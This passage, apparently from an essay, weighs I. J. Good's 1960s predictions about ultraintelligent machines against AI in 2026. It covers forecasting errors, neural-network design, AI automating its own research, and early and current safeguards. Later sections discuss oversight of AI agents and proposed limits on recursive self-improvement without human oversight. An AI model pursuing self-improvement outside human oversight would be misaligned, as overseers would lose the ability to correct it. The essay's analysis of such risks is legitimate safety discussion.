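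Good supported the 1962 date with an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good put the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

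This argument might explain why the step from a machine with a lizard's intelligence to one with Newton's would be short, but it gives no reason to expect the lizard-level machine by any particular year, and the date of 1978 depends on when that machine arrives. It also assumes that engineers would have to follow the same order as evolution. Good described his lizard as "totally unable to play draughts", but computers could already play draughts in 1962. By 2026 they were solving research problems in mathematics, and engineers had not needed to build a lizard-level machine first.

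Good's expected wait for the machine grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970, which put its arrival in 1994. His margin of "± 10" years was also too narrow, which is more surprising in a statistician. Muehlhauser does not report what the margin stood for. If Good meant the standard deviation of a bell curve, he was in effect giving odds of well over 1,000 to 1 that the machine would exist by the end of 2026. If he meant that it was as likely as not to arrive between 1984 and 2004, the odds were about 65 to 1.

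Good was optimistic even for his time. In a 1972 survey that Michie published, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Good's date was 22 years away in 1972, and he expected a machine far beyond human level.

Other early forecasters made the same kind of mistake. The median wait in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions about human-level AI, is 30 years. All six predictions from before 1980 are shorter than that, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between the forecasters' ages and the waits they predicted, which counts against the popular explanation that people predict AI for a time when they will still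 be alive to see it. Good's own forecast may fit that explanation, since he would be 77 for most of 1994.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that experts are generally poor at tasks like predicting when AI will arrive. They found no visible difference between the dates given by experts and non-experts, and no sign that the dates were converging. Good also had no missed dates of his own to learn from, because none of his earlier dates had passed when he wrote the 1970 article.

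### What the machine would be made of

Good predicted the design much more accurately. In the 1965 abstract, he thought the first ultraintelligent machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". He also thought it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a huge number of operations at once, even though a computer's pulses might come a million times faster than the brain's. The leading models of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks, and they run on chips that do thousands of multiplications at once.

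This view was unfashionable by the time the 1970 article appeared. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for research on them soon almost disappeared. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had pointed out in 1963 that simulated networks contained a few thousand nerve cells at best, and he expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two. But in 1961 he had said that a machine good at recognising patterns or translating languages might have no single component with an easily described function, which fits today's networks as well as anything Good wrote.

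The theory of the brain that fills most of Good's 1965 paper played no part in any of this. Engineers build language models by adjusting the strengths of a network's connections, using a numerical rule, until the network predicts text well, rather than by assembling them from Good's subassemblies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the usual measure of success, loss or perplexity, as the ability to compress the information in text. With the model's help, a computer needs three bits to record the correct next word if the model gives that word a probability of one in eight, and two bits if the probability is one in four.

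The theory's idea that handling meanings saves storage has held up, though. A network that must record text in few bits does better if it learns what the text is about. Good's expectation that reward and punishment would teach a machine these meanings fits today's models less well. They first learn a great deal from prediction alone, and training by reward then teaches them to solve science problems and write code.

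### Machines that design machines

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so a single one at which people still do better is enough to rule a machine out.

The machines of 2026 come closest in mathematics, where a machine that solves a famous open problem has done better on it than every mathematician who tried. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve problems that had been open for many years. It also beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unfamiliar environments.

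Good's explosion depends on a different activity, the design of machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. They are better at some parts of this work than others.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. In each, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate coding program ran the experiments for every model. They recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks, and scored each model by how little computing it needed to match the best human attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95% confidence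 interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be slight or very large.

The efficiency of leading models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which is a factor of 16 a year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 a year. The same models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both are reasonable measures of skill, but only the efficiency trend looks like the start of Good's intelligence explosion.

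Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems. Choosing a problem is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers by human researchers in the same four areas of computing. The agents fell well short, and were better at finding the general directions a field was taking than at turning them into concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found roughly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both results may be right, since the fields and measures differ.

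The weakest results are in safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from luck. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

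The human score somewhat overstates how well people judge proposals. Before they discussed the proposals in pairs, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the cases where researchers felt strongly confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model that judged research better than any human would also sometimes disagree with the human judges, and TASTE would count those disagreements as errors. *IdeaTaste*, which measures agreement with human papers, has the same problem. Tests of this kind can show that a model is worse than people, but could not show that it is far better, as Good's definition requires.

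Still, models do better on these tests at experiments to improve AI's capabilities than at recognising good work on AI safety. This fits poorly with Good's 1965 hope that the machine would tell people how to keep it under control.

No machine of 2026 therefore meets Good's definition. But the definition is stricter than his argument requires, since a machine could be mediocre at judging political science and still design its own successor. His argument depends on how much each generation of machines adds to the next, and the objection about diminishing returns applies there. A doubling time for skill doesn't measure how much the machines add, because it doesn't separate their contribution from that of people and additional computing power.

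METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain about it. Better tests may not come soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

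### The safeguards

Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, but by then they had barely started. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, only three years after Good's paper, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's earlier predictions had failed. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992.

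The few people who took up the subject worked from the 1965 paper. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz softened its opening sentence, writing that human survival "may depend" on building such a machine soon, or that the machine might instead take over and leave people with no purpose. In 1993 Vinge quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and complained that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Good had pursued them in the off-switch story in his 1970 article, which Vinge seems not to have known. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could destroy humanity, also credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's "seminal paper" of 1965.

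The first citations of the 1970 article for its treatment of ultraintelligent machines seem to date from 2012. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) lists it with Good's 1959 and 1965 works as a source for the intelligence explosion, the least new idea in the article. Muehlhauser's timeline, from the same year, reintroduced the passages on the association, the off switch and the zombie world.

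By then other people had founded several organisations of the kind Good wanted, apparently without knowing that he had asked for one. Members of an email list for the extropians, a group of technological optimists, discussed such questions hundreds of times during the 1990s. Yudkowsky and two supporters started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission changed from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI, so at first it was closer to a project to build AI than to the association Good wanted. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005 under Bostrom.

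Governments took up AI safety later still. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked as a codebreaker. That month the British government also set up a state institute to test advanced models. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, first published in full in January 2025.

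Good hoped for discussion by 1980 and expected the machine in 1994, which would have left 14 years to prepare. A machine built in 1994 would have arrived six years before the Singularity Institute was founded. People got a chance to prepare only because Good was wrong about when the machine would arrive, as well as about the safeguards.

Outside bodies still depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but used its right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has since proposed that the public should be able to follow how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. The second is close to what Good wanted, although he wanted people to watch the machines' "motivation",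 which is harder to see than their actions.

### Work and peace

In 1959 Good wrote that people would no longer need to work once machines had taken over science and technology. He made this prediction conditional on an intelligence explosion, so the fact that most adults still work in 2026 does not refute it.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a reason to doubt the claim even on its own terms. He predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he expected people to keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest. For example, a machine might do 100 accounts or dig 10 holes in an hour, while a person does 5 accounts or digs 2 holes. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to dig one hole it could do 10 accounts, whereas the person could do only 2½. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to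 leave the digging to people. Simon's list of safe jobs included operating earth-moving equipment, face-to-face service and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving". The last of these no longer looks safe, now that machines solve open problems in mathematics.

Press-button peace has no clear counterpart in 2026. Good wanted computers to help governments cooperate, and some of the people building AI are now trying to cooperate on limiting it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, defined partly by loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback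 is that loss is measured before the reward-based training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability.
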